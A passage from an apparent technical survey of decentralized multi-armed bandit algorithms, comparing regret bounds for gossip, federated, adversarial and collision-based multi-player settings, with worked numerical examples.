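Earlier bounds depend on N even in the leading term. According to Liu and colleagues, the group's leading term is N² times the central learner's in *Federated Bandit* and N times in Xu and Klabjan's bound.

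In the experiments, GSE had lower regret than DrFed-UCB, Xu and Klabjan's algorithm, over 10,000 rounds with links that worked 90 percent of the time, slightly less often than DrFed-UCB's guarantee requires. One test used 16 agents and five arms with artificial rewards. The other used film ratings from 20 MovieLens users, with the users as agents and five genres as arms. GSE's regret hardly rose after an initial period of exploration. It was lower when links were more reliable, and lower on the complete graph than on a grid or a network of ten agents with three neighbours each.

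In the artificial data, each agent's average rewards are the same increasing sequence multiplied by a number specific to that agent. All agents therefore rank the arms in the same order and could each find the best one alone, so this data does not test whether agents can overcome misleading local data. The film ratings are a better test because people prefer different genres.

### Does the cost of mixing have to grow with time?

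Since τ and L both grow with ln T, the network affects the growing part of GSE's regret. Its regret therefore keeps moving away from the central learner's for as long as the game lasts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Federated Multi-armed Bandits with Fully Distributed Communication*, avoid this. They combine successive elimination with an estimator of the common average that has no bias. *Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits* gives their regret per agent as of order

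Σₖ ln T/(NΔₖ) + K√N/ρ,

where ρ is the spectral gap.

A rough calculation for a fixed network shows how a term like K√N/ρ can arise. After n plays of an arm, one more result changes an agent's own average by at most about 1/n. The disagreement from a change s rounds ago has shrunk to (1 − ρ)ˢ of its original size. The powers of 1 − ρ sum to 1/ρ, so the total disagreement from all past changes is about √N/(ρn). This falls to the size of the gap Δ after about √N/(ρΔ) plays. Each of these plays adds Δ to the regret, so the arm adds about √N/ρ in total, regardless of the number of rounds.

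GSE's interval instead allows for τ rounds of changes at full size. The logarithm in τ is there because the intervals must hold in all T rounds even though the links fail at random. The longer the game, the more likely mixing is to go unusually badly at some point.

*Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits* notes that Zhang and colleagues' method needs more communication than plain gossip. But GSE's agents also exchange lists of surviving arms, so extra communication alone does not explain the difference. The best possible regret for agents restricted to plain gossip with heterogeneous stochastic rewards is still unknown.

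The K√N/ρ term does not grow, but it can still be large. In the running example, on the cycle with weights of 1/2 and 1/4, it is about 20,000 per agent, ignoring constants, which is again more than an agent could lose in 100,000 rounds.

Short messages seem to be enough for a good leading term in the regret. *Federated Multi-Armed Bandits with Efficient Bit-Level Communications* (Zhang et al., 2025) obtains individual regret of order ln T/N while reducing the number of exchanges and bits sent.

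*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (Wang and Xu, 2026) extends the random-network model to rewards with several components and reports a network term of order N³ ln T. The proof requires the UCB bonus to eventually fall below half the gap, but the bonus contains a constant of at least 2√N, which exceeds any possible gap. The bound therefore does not follow from the argument.

### What the distance between agents makes unavoidable

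Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound for the leading term. They adapt the proof of the Lai–Robbins bound by raising an inferior arm's average reward by the same amount for every agent in the altered problem. Each play of this arm is then equally informative whichever agent makes it, so the group must gather as much evidence as a single learner. For Gaussian rewards with variance 1, the bound is essentially the original one, Σₖ 2 ln T/Δₖ. GSE's leading term is therefore of the right order, although its constant is far larger.

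They prove no matching lower bound for the network terms, but they argue informally that information on a cycle needs about N/p rounds to reach every agent, which should make group regret of order N²/p unavoidable.

For example, suppose 100 agents form a cycle with perfect links and choose between two arms. For ten adjacent agents, one arm always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. For the remaining 90, both arms pay 0.5. Averaged over all agents, the arms pay 0.55 and 0.45, and only the ten agents' rewards determine which is better.

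During the first d rounds, an agent d links from the nearest of the ten cannot know which arm is better. If each arm is equally likely to be the better one, the agent loses at least 0.05 per round on average over those rounds, whatever rule it follows. The distances of the other 90 agents add up to 2,070, so their average combined loss is at least about 104 on one of the two versions of the problem. A central learner would know which arm is better after one play by any of the ten.

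This loss is of order N·D·Δ, where D is the network's diameter, and does not grow with T. Coop-SE's individual guarantee does not depend on the diameter, and the loss shows that no such guarantee is possible when rewards are heterogeneous. An agent may then need evidence from the far side of the network, whereas nearby agents can supply all the evidence it needs when rewards are homogeneous. Neither this example nor any known lower bound explains why a network term should grow like ln T.

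### When the averages change

If average rewards change during the game, agents may have to learn the best arm again. *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (Peng, 2026) distinguishes changes in each agent's average rewards from changes in the best common arm. Suppose arm 1 gives agent A an average reward of 0.8 and agent B 0.4, while arm 2 gives them 0.4 and 0.6. If the agents swap these values every 1,000 rounds, each agent's averages change 99 times in 100,000 rounds, but the averages across both agents stay at 0.6 for arm 1 and 0.5 for arm 2. An algorithm that restarts after every local change would repeat its exploration 99 times, even though arm 1 remains the best common arm.

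Peng's algorithm, Decision-Relevant Fresh Comparison (DRFC), ignores local changes. All agents play the current candidate arm. Every M rounds they compare the arms again, using only new data:

1. Every agent plays each surviving arm equally often, in its own random order, so that changes during the test do not systematically favor one arm.
2. The agents forward their results with a label for the source. This lets them discard duplicates and give every agent the same weight.
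3. They drop arms that are clearly worse than another on the common average.
4. If the last remaining arm is not the current candidate, they announce the change, wait until the announcement has reached everyone, and switch.

Testing more often uses more plays on inferior arms but shortens the time agents spend on an outdated arm. Let S be the number of changes of the best common arm and h the number of plays per arm in one block of a test. Tests and outdated arms contribute regret of order NK(h + D)T/M and NSM, respectively, up to logarithmic factors. With the best choice of M, the total is about N·√(K(h + D)·S·T). The regret then grows like √T instead of ln T, but the bound does not depend on the number of local changes.

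Peng simulated a problem with 249 local changes in which the best arm stayed the same. DRFC had an average regret of 180. Two methods that reacted to local changes had regrets of about 18,000 and 19,000.

When the best common arm does change, the distance between agents matters again. Suppose that on the cycle of 100 agents, the two arms swap rewards for the ten decisive agents after everyone has settled on the better arm. The other 90 see no change in their own rewards, so each keeps playing the old arm and loses 0.1 per round until the news arrives. Even if the ten notice the change immediately, the 90 together lose about 207. An agent could avoid the delay only by playing the other arm often beforehand, which would have added regret then.

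Peng proves a lower bound on regret of order N·D·Δ per change for a broom-shaped network, a chain with many agents attached to one end. This bound does not apply to a central learner, which can redirect every agent in the next round. A central learner still has to detect the change, and Peng proves a separate lower bound of order (K − 1)/Δ per change for detection. Because the two bounds come from different problems, they show that regret must sometimes reach the larger of the two, but not that it must reach their sum.

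(Both proofs use homogeneous rewards and further conditions. With homogeneous rewards, a distant agent might also notice the change by testing the other arm itself, which the 90 agents in the example cannot do. Peng's regret counts the rewards that agents actually receive instead of the common averages. The two measures agree when all agents play the same arm, but an agent that plays its own favorite can have negative regret by Peng's measure.)

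Delay therefore adds roughly the same sum to the regret each time the best arm changes, instead of only once. If the best arm on the cycle changes every 1,000 rounds, the 90 agents lose about 20,500 over 100,000 rounds because of distance alone. At a steady rate of change, this loss grows in proportion to T.

An arm may also fall behind only temporarily. For this case, Peng compares the agents with the arm that is best on average over a longer period. The agents use a sliding window of recent tests and switch only if another arm has a better average over the whole window. If rewards rise and fall periodically, agents using a window shorter than half a period can mistake a temporary dip for a real change. A longer window avoids such false switches but delays the response to real changes. In 30 runs on MovieLens ratings in which the best arm on average never changed, the sliding-window method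 made no false switches and had a regret of about 2,710. Three faster detectors had regrets between about 3,050 and 3,870, and false switches were common with all three.

### Agents that can play only some arms

Agents can also differ in which arms are available to them. *Cooperative Bandit Learning in Directed Networks with Arm-Access Constraints* gives the example of agents in different places or with different sensors. The average rewards here are again the same for everyone. Measured against the best arm overall, the group's loss has two parts:

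Σᵢ T·(μ* − μᵢ*) + R(T),

where μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μᵢ* is that of the best arm available to agent i. The first part depends only on access, and the second is the regret against each agent's best available arm.

Suppose two arms have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and 50 of 100 agents can play only the worse one. Over 100,000 rounds, the first part is 50 × 100,000 × 0.1 = 500,000, whatever the agents do. A central learner that had to act through the same agents would lose just as much. Decentralization does not cause this loss, so only R(T) is relevant to the comparison.

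An agent only needs to rank the arms that it can play itself. With homogeneous rewards, it can do this alone with regret of order ln T, and messages only make learning faster. The paper nevertheless calls cooperation essential, because there may be no agent that can explore all the arms.

Limited access can even reduce R(T). In the example, the 50 agents that have only the worse arm play it in every round without adding to R(T). If they share their results, the other 50 learn that arm's average reward almost without playing it, and so with almost no regret. A central learner with full access would incur about 81 in regret to gather the same evidence.

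If only one agent can play an inferior arm, the others cannot help test it, so that agent takes as long to rule it out as it would alone. On networks with one-way links, information about an arm also spreads slowly if the agents that can play it have little influence on the rest.

The agents in the paper pass on total rewards and play counts even for arms they cannot play, so that the information can travel through them. Each agent divides its totals equally among itself and the agents it can send to, which preserves the network-wide sums even if links work in only one direction. Weighting by play counts does no harm here, because each arm has the same reward distribution for every agent. *Distributed Bandits with Heterogeneous Agents* (Yang et al., 2022) had earlier studied agents that can play only some of the arms and make decisions at different rates. It also compares each agent with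 its best local arm.

Communication becomes necessary again if every agent has to identify the best arm overall. Mitra, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Exploiting Heterogeneity in Robust Federated Best-Arm Identification*, study agents that can each sample only some of the arms and communicate through a server. An agent on its own cannot compare its arms with those it can't sample, however long it experiments. Their algorithm, Fed-SEL, combines successive elimination with local sampling to find the best arm overall with little communication.

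## What if the rewards follow no fixed distribution?

In Peng's problem, averages change only occasionally, so agents can rely on what they have learned for a while. In an adversarial bandit, results can change arbitrarily from round to round. Before the game, an adversary chooses the result of every arm in every round, knowing the agents' algorithm but not the random numbers they will draw. Papers on this problem use losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, which only reverses the sign. Regret is an agent's expected total loss minus the total loss of the best single arm over all T rounds.

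Without average rewards, there are no gaps Δ between arms, so the regret bounds have no ln T/Δ terms. The bounds must hold for every possible table of losses, and in general they grow like √T.

### Learning from estimated losses

Agents must choose at random, because otherwise the adversary could predict each play and give it a loss of 1. Exp3, the standard algorithm for a single learner, keeps a probability pₖ of playing each arm k. If the learner plays arm k and incurs a loss of ℓ, it uses importance weighting, recording an estimated loss of ℓ/pₖ for this arm and 0 for all others. For example, an arm with a loss of 0.5 and a probability of 0.1 gets an estimate of 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.5. The learner then multiplies each arm's probability by e^(−η × estimated loss), where η is the learning rate, and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one.

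The estimates are correct on average but noisy, and the noise determines the regret. The standard bound is

ln K/η + (η/2) · Σₜ Σₖ pₖ · (mean square of arm k's estimate).

The mean square is at most 1/pₖ, so the K arms together contribute at most K per round. With the best η, the regret is at most √(2KT ln K). A learner that saw every arm's loss in each round would not need to divide by pₖ, and its bound would be √(2T ln K). The best possible order is √(KT) for the learner that sees only the chosen arm's loss and √(T ln K) for the one that sees them all.

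Sharing results can reduce the noise, but it cannot take an agent below the regret of a learner that sees everything. A central learner that makes N plays per round has regret per agent of order

√((1 + K/N)·T),

up to logarithmic factors. With fixed distributions the corresponding figure was √(KT/N), which vanishes as the number of agents grows. Here the 1 remains.

### Why delay now multiplies the regret

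When rewards have fixed distributions, a delay adds only a fixed amount to the regret, because an old result is as informative as a new one. An adversary, however, can make old results useless. Suppose that every result arrives 50 rounds late. The adversary draws new losses at random every 50 rounds and repeats them in between, so the learner finds out the current losses only when they are about to change. In effect, the learner makes T/50 decisions, each of which counts 50 times as much as usual. Its regret is therefore 50·√(T/50) = √50·√T, ignoring other factors, or about seven times the regret without delay.

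In a two-armed bandit over 100,000 rounds, the delay raises the lower bound on regret from about 186 to about 1,316 for a learner that sees both arms' losses. With fixed distributions and a gap of 0.1, the same delay would add at most 5 to the UCB bound. The lower bound grows by the same factor of about seven however long the game lasts, so the network affects the √T term itself.

### When all agents face the same losses

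Suppose first that an arm has the same loss for every agent that plays it in a given round. Two agents that play the same arm in that round learn the same thing, so sharing helps because an agent learns the losses of more arms. Each isolated agent has regret of order √(KT), and communication can reduce this by a factor of at most about √K. This factor is small with two arms, so the examples below use 100 arms and the cycle of 100 agents.

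Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Mansour (2019), in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, analyze an algorithm called Exp3-Coop, which they had first presented in 2016 with Alberto Minora. Agents forward records over up to w links, and each record includes the probabilities with which the agent chose its arm. In every round, an agent uses the results that are exactly w rounds old, from itself and from all agents within w links. If at least one of them played arm k, the estimated loss is ℓ/q, where

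q = 1 − Π(1 − pₖ)

is the probability that at least one of them would play it. The product runs over these agents, each with its own pₖ. If three agents each play an arm with probability 0.1, q is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. A loss of 0.5 then gives an estimate of 1.85 instead of 5, and the limit on the mean square falls from 10 to 3.7.

For long games, the average regret per agent is of order

√((w + 1 + (K/N)·α)·T ln K),

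plus a term of order w ln T. Here α is the largest number of agents of whom no two are within w links of each other. A larger w means a longer wait but also more agents to learn from, which makes α smaller. On the cycle, α is 100/(w + 1), rounded down. With 100 arms, the expression in front of T ln K is 101 for isolated agents (w = 0), 20 for w = 9 and 52 for w = 50, where everyone hears everyone. The best choice reduces the bound by a factor of 2.2, and waiting for the whole network reduces it by only 1.4.

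Computing α is hard in general, but agents can choose w without knowing the network. On any connected network, w = √K gives average regret of order K^(1/4)·√(T ln K), compared with √(KT) for isolated agents. Each agent has at least w/2 others within w/2 links, and any two agents in this neighbourhood are at most w links apart. Therefore, at most about 2N/w agents can all be more than w links from one another.

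The analysis of Exp3-Coop also established, up to logarithmic factors, how much delay increases a single learner's regret in an adversarial bandit. The regret is of order √((w + K)·T), so the delay w adds to the number of arms K. Running w + 1 copies of Exp3 in turn, so that each copy has its result before its next play, gives a bound of √((w + 1)·K·T), which is almost six times as large with 100 arms and a delay of 50 rounds. Exp3-Coop does better because its probabilities change slowly. If the learning rate is small enough, no probability grows by more than a factor of 1 + 1/w per round, or e over the whole delay, so late estimates remain useful.

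Agents in different parts of a network may do better with different waiting times. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues consider a large, fully linked group with a chain of other agents attached. With 10,000 agents, 100 of them in the chain, and 10,000 arms, the best waiting time shared by all agents is about ten rounds, and the factor multiplying T ln K is about 20. If agents in the group wait one round and those in the chain wait 100, that factor falls to about 4, ignoring an extra logarithmic factor.

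### Guarantees for the individual agent

The Exp3-Coop bound applies to the average regret over agents. On a cycle it also holds for each agent, because all positions are alike. It holds for each agent on any network if the waiting time w equals the network's diameter, since all agents then use the same results and make the same updates. On other networks with shorter waiting times, some agents may do much worse than the average.

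Bar-On and Mansour solved this problem by letting well-connected agents lead. Certain agents become centers and run Exp3-Coop with w = 1. The neighbours of a center copy its probabilities, so the center sees several draws per round from nearly the same probabilities as its own. Agents further away copy too, each from a neighbour closer to the center. For games of at least K² ln K rounds, the regret of every agent is of order

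√((1 + K/nᵥ)·T)

up to logarithmic factors, where nᵥ is the number of the agent's neighbours, counting itself.

An agent far from its center copies old probabilities, but this does little harm if the center has many neighbours. In the proof, each link between an agent and its center reduces the center's effective number of neighbours by a factor of e^(1/6), or about 15 percent. An agent with nᵥ = 3 can therefore copy a center with 30 neighbours from up to 13 links away and still have at least as good a guarantee as its own neighbourhood would give. Agents that know the network can work out the centers in advance. Otherwise, they choose centers by exchanging random numbers during the first part of the game, which adds only a logarithmic factor.

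On the cycle, every agent has nᵥ = 3, so with 100 arms the factor multiplying T is about 34. The factor is lower, at 20, for Exp3-Coop with w = 9, because its agents forward records and so get evidence from beyond their direct neighbours.

Yi and Vojnović (2022), in *On Regret-Optimal Cooperative Nonstochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, allow each link to delay messages by τ rounds. They state that every agent's worst-case regret is at least of the order of the larger of

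√(KT/nᵥ) and √(τT ln K).

Both parts need restrictions that the theorem does not state. The proof of the part with nᵥ counts only information about the neighbours' own plays. That part can't hold for agents that forward records, because on a large cycle its lower bound, √(KT/3), grows like √K, while the Exp3-Coop upper bound grows only like K^(1/4), apart from logarithmic factors. The part with τ assumes that an agent's own results are also delayed. An isolated agent that sees its own losses at once has regret of order √(KT) for any τ, so this part must fail when τ ln K is much larger than K.

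The same paper has two algorithms that replace the exponential weights of Exp3. Their rule, based on Tsallis entropy, reduces the probabilities of poor arms more slowly. In the first algorithm, CFTRL, agents again copy centers. If there are at least as many arms as any agent has neighbours, and the game is long enough, its individual regret is of order

√(KT/nᵥ) + τ ln K · √(n_c·T),

where n_c is the number of neighbours of the agent's center, again counting itself. The √(ln K) factor of Bar-On and Mansour's method is gone from the first term, and on a cycle this improves the bound, constants aside, once there are about 80 arms. But the second term grows in proportion to τ. In the other algorithm, DFTRL, all agents follow the same rule, and the delay adds only √(τT ln K) to the average regret. The drawback is that neighbours help less with the rest of the regret. Yi and Vojnović leave open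 whether one algorithm can have the best dependence on both the number of arms and the delay.

In simulations with three agents and many arms, CFTRL and DFTRL both had lower regret than Exp3-Coop and the method of Bar-On and Mansour. On a star of 20 agents, CFTRL's regret rose faster with the delay than DFTRL's, which is consistent with the bounds. However, the losses in all these tests came from fixed distributions, so the tests do not show how the algorithms perform against an adversary.

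### When the losses differ between agents

The adversary can also choose a separate loss for every agent. As with heterogeneous rewards, the goal is to find the arm with the lowest loss averaged over all agents, and the regret of an isolated agent can grow in proportion to T. In *Doubly Adversarial Federated Bandits*, Yi and Vojnović (2023) give the example of news recommendation apps, which look for articles that are popular across a region, although tastes differ between users and change over time, for instance during a football World Cup.

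In their algorithm, FedExp3, every agent keeps an estimate of each arm's total loss. In each round it averages these estimates with its neighbours' and adds its own new importance-weighted estimate. The regret of every agent is of order

ρ^(−1/3)·(KT)^(2/3)

up to logarithmic factors, where ρ is the spectral gap. This was the first method for adversarial bandits in which agents achieve regret below order T without telling each other which arms they played, what they lost or which probabilities they used.

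The power 2/3 comes from a trade-off between keeping estimates small and limiting exploration. A new estimate has full weight at the agent that made it and spreads slowly to the others, so a single very large estimate can mislead that agent for a long time. To keep estimates small, agents must give every arm a substantial minimum probability, but each play made for this reason can add to the regret. With two arms and a cycle of 100 agents using lazy weights (1/2 for the agent itself and 1/4 for each neighbour), the recommended settings make agents choose at random for the first 28,000 rounds. After 100,000 rounds, they would still choose at random about two thirds of the time.

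FedExp3 nevertheless had clearly lower regret than GossipUCB, an algorithm designed for fixed distributions, on all three networks in a test with MovieLens film ratings. The test used 3,364 users as agents and 20 genres as arms, with each user's ratings in the order the user gave them.

### Freezing play while gossip catches up

*Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits*, by Qiu, Zhang and Cesa-Bianchi, avoids this conflict by separating learning from communication. The agents divide time into blocks of B rounds. In each block, an agent does the following:

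1. It takes its probabilities from a learning algorithm, mixes in a random choice with probability 1/T, and keeps the result fixed for the whole block.
2. It plays B rounds and adds up its importance-weighted estimates.
3. During the same rounds, it runs accelerated gossip on the totals from the previous block.
4. At the end, it passes the result of the gossip to the learning algorithm.

The learning algorithm thus receives nearly exact network-wide averages, but one block late. This makes the problem an ordinary adversarial bandit with delayed feedback, so any algorithm for such bandits will work. The simplest solution is to run two copies of an exponential-weights rule, one for odd blocks and one for even blocks. Each copy then has the results of its last block before it chooses again.

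Agents hardly need to explore at random because the gossip runs long enough to deal with huge estimates. The 1/T share of random choice ensures that no estimate for a single play exceeds KT. Accelerated gossip reduces disagreement exponentially, so even if the estimates are that large, a logarithmic factor in the block length is enough to make the remaining error negligible. For blocks of

B = ln((KT)⁶·√(14N)) / ((1 − 1/√2)·√ρ) rounds, rounded up,

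the regret of every agent is at most

2·√(2 ln K · (B + 3K/N) · T) + 10.

Up to logarithmic factors, this is √((ρ^(−1/2) + K/N)·T).

The two terms in the bracket come from the mean square of the averaged estimates, which governs the regret as in Exp3. An arm's true loss over a block, averaged across agents, can be as large as B, so its square can be as large as B², even if agents saw the losses of all arms. Noise adds another 3KB/N, which is divided by N because the average combines independent draws by N agents. Summing over the T/B blocks gives (B + 3K/N)·T.

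The regret therefore consists of a communication term of order ρ^(−1/4)·√T and a bandit term of order √(KT/N). The bandit term arises because agents see only one loss per play. It has the same order as each agent's share of the centralized minimax benchmark for fixed distributions. The communication term would remain even if agents saw every arm's loss for themselves.

On the cycle with lazy weights, ρ^(−1/2) is about 32. With two arms, K/N is 0.02, so the communication term dominates. The bandit term becomes larger only when K/N exceeds 32, which takes about 3,200 arms, and the number of arms needed grows like N² on larger cycles. For two arms and 100,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the new method's rate gives regret of about 1,800 per agent, compared with about 34,000 for FedExp3 and about 320 for the central learner. The factor of 5.6 between the new method and the central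 learner does not shrink in longer games.

The logarithms matter at this horizon. By the formula above, a block lasts about 8,350 rounds, so there are about 12 blocks. The full bound is about 68,000, which is more than agents could lose by always choosing at random (at most 50,000). Over ten million rounds, the bound is about 790,000, or a sixth of the most that random choice could lose.

### Is the communication cost unavoidable?

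Qiu and colleagues prove a lower bound of order

√(ρ^(−1/2)·T ln K + KT/N).

This lower bound matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors, but it does not hold for every network. For any algorithm and any large enough N and T, an agent has at least this much regret on some network of N agents, with some gossip matrix and some table of losses. This restriction applies only to the communication term. The bandit term is unavoidable on every network, because agents with all possible links could imitate agents with fewer links.

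Yi and Vojnović argue that communication delays add to regret, using a network with two distant groups that each contain a quarter of the agents. Only agents in one group ever have losses above zero, and the adversary repeats each set of losses for about as long as a message takes to reach the other group. Agents in that other group see only zeros in their own results, so they always learn about the losses too late. This is the same delay argument as before, except that an agent cannot avoid the delay by relying on its own results.

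The cycle has two such groups. If 25 adjacent agents have all the losses, the 25 agents opposite them are at least 26 links away. With two arms and 100,000 rounds, the argument shows that each of those opposite agents has regret of at least about 240, to leading order. On larger cycles this lower bound grows like √N, as ρ^(−1/4) does, so the bound on the regret due to communication has the right order on cycles, up to logarithms.

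In a star network of 100 agents, however, weights of 1/(δ + 1) make ρ^(−1/2) equal to 10, although the diameter is only 2. If agents forwarded their estimates instead of averaging them, the same reduction would work with a delay of two rounds. The rate with ρ is therefore optimal for the worst-case network, but some networks allow lower regret.

The table compares the methods on the cycle of 100 agents with 100 arms, leaving out constants and logarithms.

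| Losses | Method | Regret per agent, divided by √T |
|---|---|---|
| Same or different | Central learner | 1.4 |
| Same | Exp3-Coop with w = 9 | 4.5 |
| Same | Copying centers (Bar-On and Mansour) | 5.9 |
| Same | Isolated agents | 10 |
| Different | Frozen blocks with accelerated gossip | 5.7 |
| Different | Isolated agents | grows like √T |

(In the last row, regret is proportional to T, so it can't be expressed as a constant multiple of √T.) If all agents face the same losses, they can ignore distant agents that aren't worth waiting for, but when the losses differ, those distant agents may have the only useful information.

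### Easier problems

Since the reduction works with any algorithm for delayed bandits, better guarantees for such algorithms carry over to the network. One of them replaces T by L*, the total loss of the best arm averaged over the agents. The regret is then of order

√(ρ^(−1/2)·L*) + √(K·L*/N) + ρ^(−1/2) + K/N

up to logarithmic factors. If the best arm loses only 0.01 per round on average, the first two terms are a tenth of their worst-case size. If it never loses anything, they disappear, and the network adds only a sum that grows at most logarithmically with T.

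Another choice of algorithm suits agents that do not know whether they face an adversary or fixed distributions. Against an adversary, the regret is still of order √((ρ^(−1/2) + K/N)·T) up to logarithms. If each agent's losses come from fixed distributions and a single arm has the lowest average loss over all agents, the main term is of order

Σₖ ln²(KNT)/(ρ·Δₖ·ln K).

This bound grows much more slowly than √T, but the squared logarithm and the factor 1/ρ make it far larger than the bounds for algorithms designed for fixed distributions. In the running example on the cycle, with two arms and a gap of 0.1, it is about four million per agent, ignoring constant factors, while an agent that always played the worse arm would lose only 10,000. The best possible rate for gossip alone is still unknown.

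### Linear losses

In an adversarial linear bandit, each arm is again a known vector with d coordinates, but in every round the adversary chooses, for each agent, the unknown vector that determines the losses. Gossiping about each arm separately would require very long messages when there are many arms.

Qiu and colleagues reduce the messages to at most 3d numbers. Before the game, the agents agree on a set of at most 3d arms, called a volumetric spanner. Every other arm is a weighted sum of these arms, and the squares of the weights add up to at most one. The agents gossip only about the estimated losses of the arms in this set, and each agent computes the rest from them. The limit on the weights keeps small gossip errors small in this step. Agents also play the arms in the set a little more often, which keeps the estimates from becoming too large.

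Up to logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow like √T, the regret of every agent is of order

√((ρ^(−1/2) + 1/N)·d·T).

The lower bound, which again holds for some network of each size, is of order √((ρ^(−1/2) + d/N)·T). The bandit term √(dT/N) is the same in both bounds, but the communication term is larger by a factor of √d in the upper bound. With ten coordinates on the cycle of 100 agents, the two bounds differ by a factor of about three. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the extra factor comes from their use of blocks rather than from communication itself, but they have not proved this.

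## Can agents match a central planner without sending messages?

So far, agents could choose the same arm without interfering with each other. But when two radio devices transmit on the same channel at once, both transmissions usually fail, and the devices often have no other link for coordinating. In the usual model of this problem, N agents choose among K arms, where N is at most K. An agent alone on its arm receives the arm's reward, while agents on the same arm collide and receive nothing.

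*A Survey on Multi-player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2022) describes a field trial in Rennes, France, in which a device used UCB to choose among three radio channels. After 129 transmissions, it was already succeeding twice as often as devices that chose at random.

Collisions change the centralized benchmark. A single learner that makes NT plays would eventually make nearly all of them on the best arm. Here only one agent at a time can earn anything from that arm, so a planner has to spread the agents over the N best arms. With the arms numbered from best to worst, the regret is

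R(T) = T·(μ₁ + … + μ_N) − E[total reward of all agents].

The planner does not know the average rewards in advance either, but it sees every result and can prevent collisions. For the planner, an arm is inferior only if it is not among the N best. Its gap Δₖ is now μ_N − μₖ, the difference from the N-th best arm, and Δ without an index is the smallest of these gaps. The planner's version of the Lai–Robbins bound, which Anantharam and colleagues proved in 1987, has the leading term

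Σₖ Δₖ ln T/d(μₖ, μ_N),

where the sum runs over the K − N inferior arms and d is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rewards of two arms.

Suppose five agents share ten arms for 100,000 rounds. Each arm gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the probability of a 1 is 0.6 for five of the arms and 0.5 for the other five. The leading term of the planner's regret is then about 282.

### The supposed price of decentralization

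*Distributed Learning in Multi-Armed Bandit with Multiple Players* (Liu and Zhao, 2009) showed that agents that send no messages can also keep their regret logarithmic. The agents take turns on the N best arms. While one plays the arm it believes is best, the next plays the second best, and so on. Agents that collide draw new random starting positions until everyone has a different one.

Liu and Zhao also proved a lower bound, higher than the planner's, for agents that share the best arms in fixed proportions. Besson and Kaufmann (2017), in *Multi-Player Bandits Revisited*, raised it to N times the planner's leading term and suggested that N was the "price of decentralized learning". In the example, their bound would be about 1,410.

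The reasoning was the same as for isolated agents, who must each gather their own evidence against every inferior arm. Both proofs assumed that agents never collide, since this seemed the most favorable case. Besson and Kaufmann even suspected that the lowest achievable regret was higher than their bound, because no known algorithm kept collisions rare enough to reach it.

### Collisions as signals

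In fact, collisions can make the regret lower. Boursier and Perchet (2018), in *SIC-MMAB*, let agents collide on purpose to send each other bits. Their algorithm assumes that all agents start in the same round and that an agent can tell when it has collided. It runs as follows:

1. For K ln T rounds, each agent picks arms at random until it plays one without a collision, and then stays there. At least one arm is always free of other agents, so a searching agent succeeds with probability at least 1/K per round. The probability that anyone is still searching at the end is at most N/T.
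2. During the next 2K rounds, the agents count and rank themselves. An agent on arm k waits for 2k rounds and then moves through the arms one by one. Agents that started on arms k and k′ therefore meet exactly once, in round k + k′.
3. In exploration phase p, every agent plays each remaining arm 2ᵖ times. All agents follow the same cyclic order from different starting points, so they do not collide.
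4. The agents then report their total rewards in binary, one pair of agents and one arm at a time. To send a 1, the sender plays the receiver's arm and both collide. To send a 0, it stays on its own arm.
5. All agents now hold the same totals. They drop an arm if at least N others are clearly better, and accept it if it is clearly among the N best. Each accepted arm goes to one agent, which plays it for the rest of the game. The others start the next exploration phase. (Once some agents have settled, only the remaining places count.)

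For the ranking in step 2, suppose three agents are on arms 2, 5 and 7. The agent on arm 2 leaves after four rounds without a collision, so it has rank 1. The agent on arm 5 collides once before it leaves and has rank 2, and the agent on arm 7 collides twice and has rank 3. By the end, each agent has collided twice, so it knows there are three agents.

The regret is at most

c₁·Σₖ ln T/Δₖ + c₂·KN·ln T + c₃·KN³·ln²(ln T/Δ²),

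where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants that do not depend on the problem. (For very small gaps, the bound limits the first term to order √(T ln T) per arm and the logarithm in the last term to ln T.) The terms correspond to exploration, to the search for separate arms and to the reports. The first has the same order as the planner's regret and contains no factor N. The cost of the reports grows more slowly than ln T because the exploration phases double in length, so the agents need few of them.

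In the example, the agents need about ten exploration phases to sort the arms, and exploring adds about 5,100 to the regret. The reports take 13,000 rounds. If half the bits are ones, the collisions add another 7,800. The total regret is about 46 times the planner's leading term and nine times the supposed lower bound.

SIC-MMAB contradicts the supposed lower bound only when there are many agents and the gaps are small, so it does not contradict it with five agents. For each inferior arm, the supposed bound grows like N·ln T/Δₖ, whereas the exploration term of SIC-MMAB grows like ln T/Δₖ regardless of the number of agents. The regret from the search for separate arms has a factor of N, but it does not grow as the gaps shrink, and later algorithms removed its dependence on T.

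### Where the old proofs failed

The Lai–Robbins argument depends on a single learner getting evidence about an inferior arm only by playing it. The older proofs applied this to each agent separately. But in SIC-MMAB, a change in one arm's average reward also changes the totals that the other agents report, which changes the pattern of collisions. An agent can therefore learn about an arm without playing it.

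Boursier and Perchet trace the mistake in Liu and Zhao's proof to the step that assumes having no collisions is the best case. A collision always loses reward in the current round, but the information it conveys can save more later. Besson and Kaufmann's proof included a term for this information but wrongly set it to zero. SIC-MMAB satisfies the conditions of both theorems, so both theorems are false.

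The factor N is correct for agents that ignore collisions. According to Boursier and Perchet's survey, Besson and Kaufmann proved this in 2019, and an algorithm from 2020 attains the bound.

### One agent explores

DPE1, from *Optimal Algorithms for Multiplayer Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Proutiere and colleagues, 2020), matches the planner's leading term exactly, so the factor c in the notation for networks is 1. Like DPE2, it has a leader that explores for everyone, but the leader announces changes in the set of best arms through collisions instead of messages. A single explorer is enough because the planner also needs only about ln T/d(μₖ, μ_N) results from each inferior arm, no matter how many agents it controls.

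The number of changes does not grow with T, so the signals add only a fixed amount to the regret. The survey gives the number of changes as order K^(3/2)·N²/Δ². In the example this is about 79,000, ignoring constants, so the guarantee is of little use for a game of 100,000 rounds.

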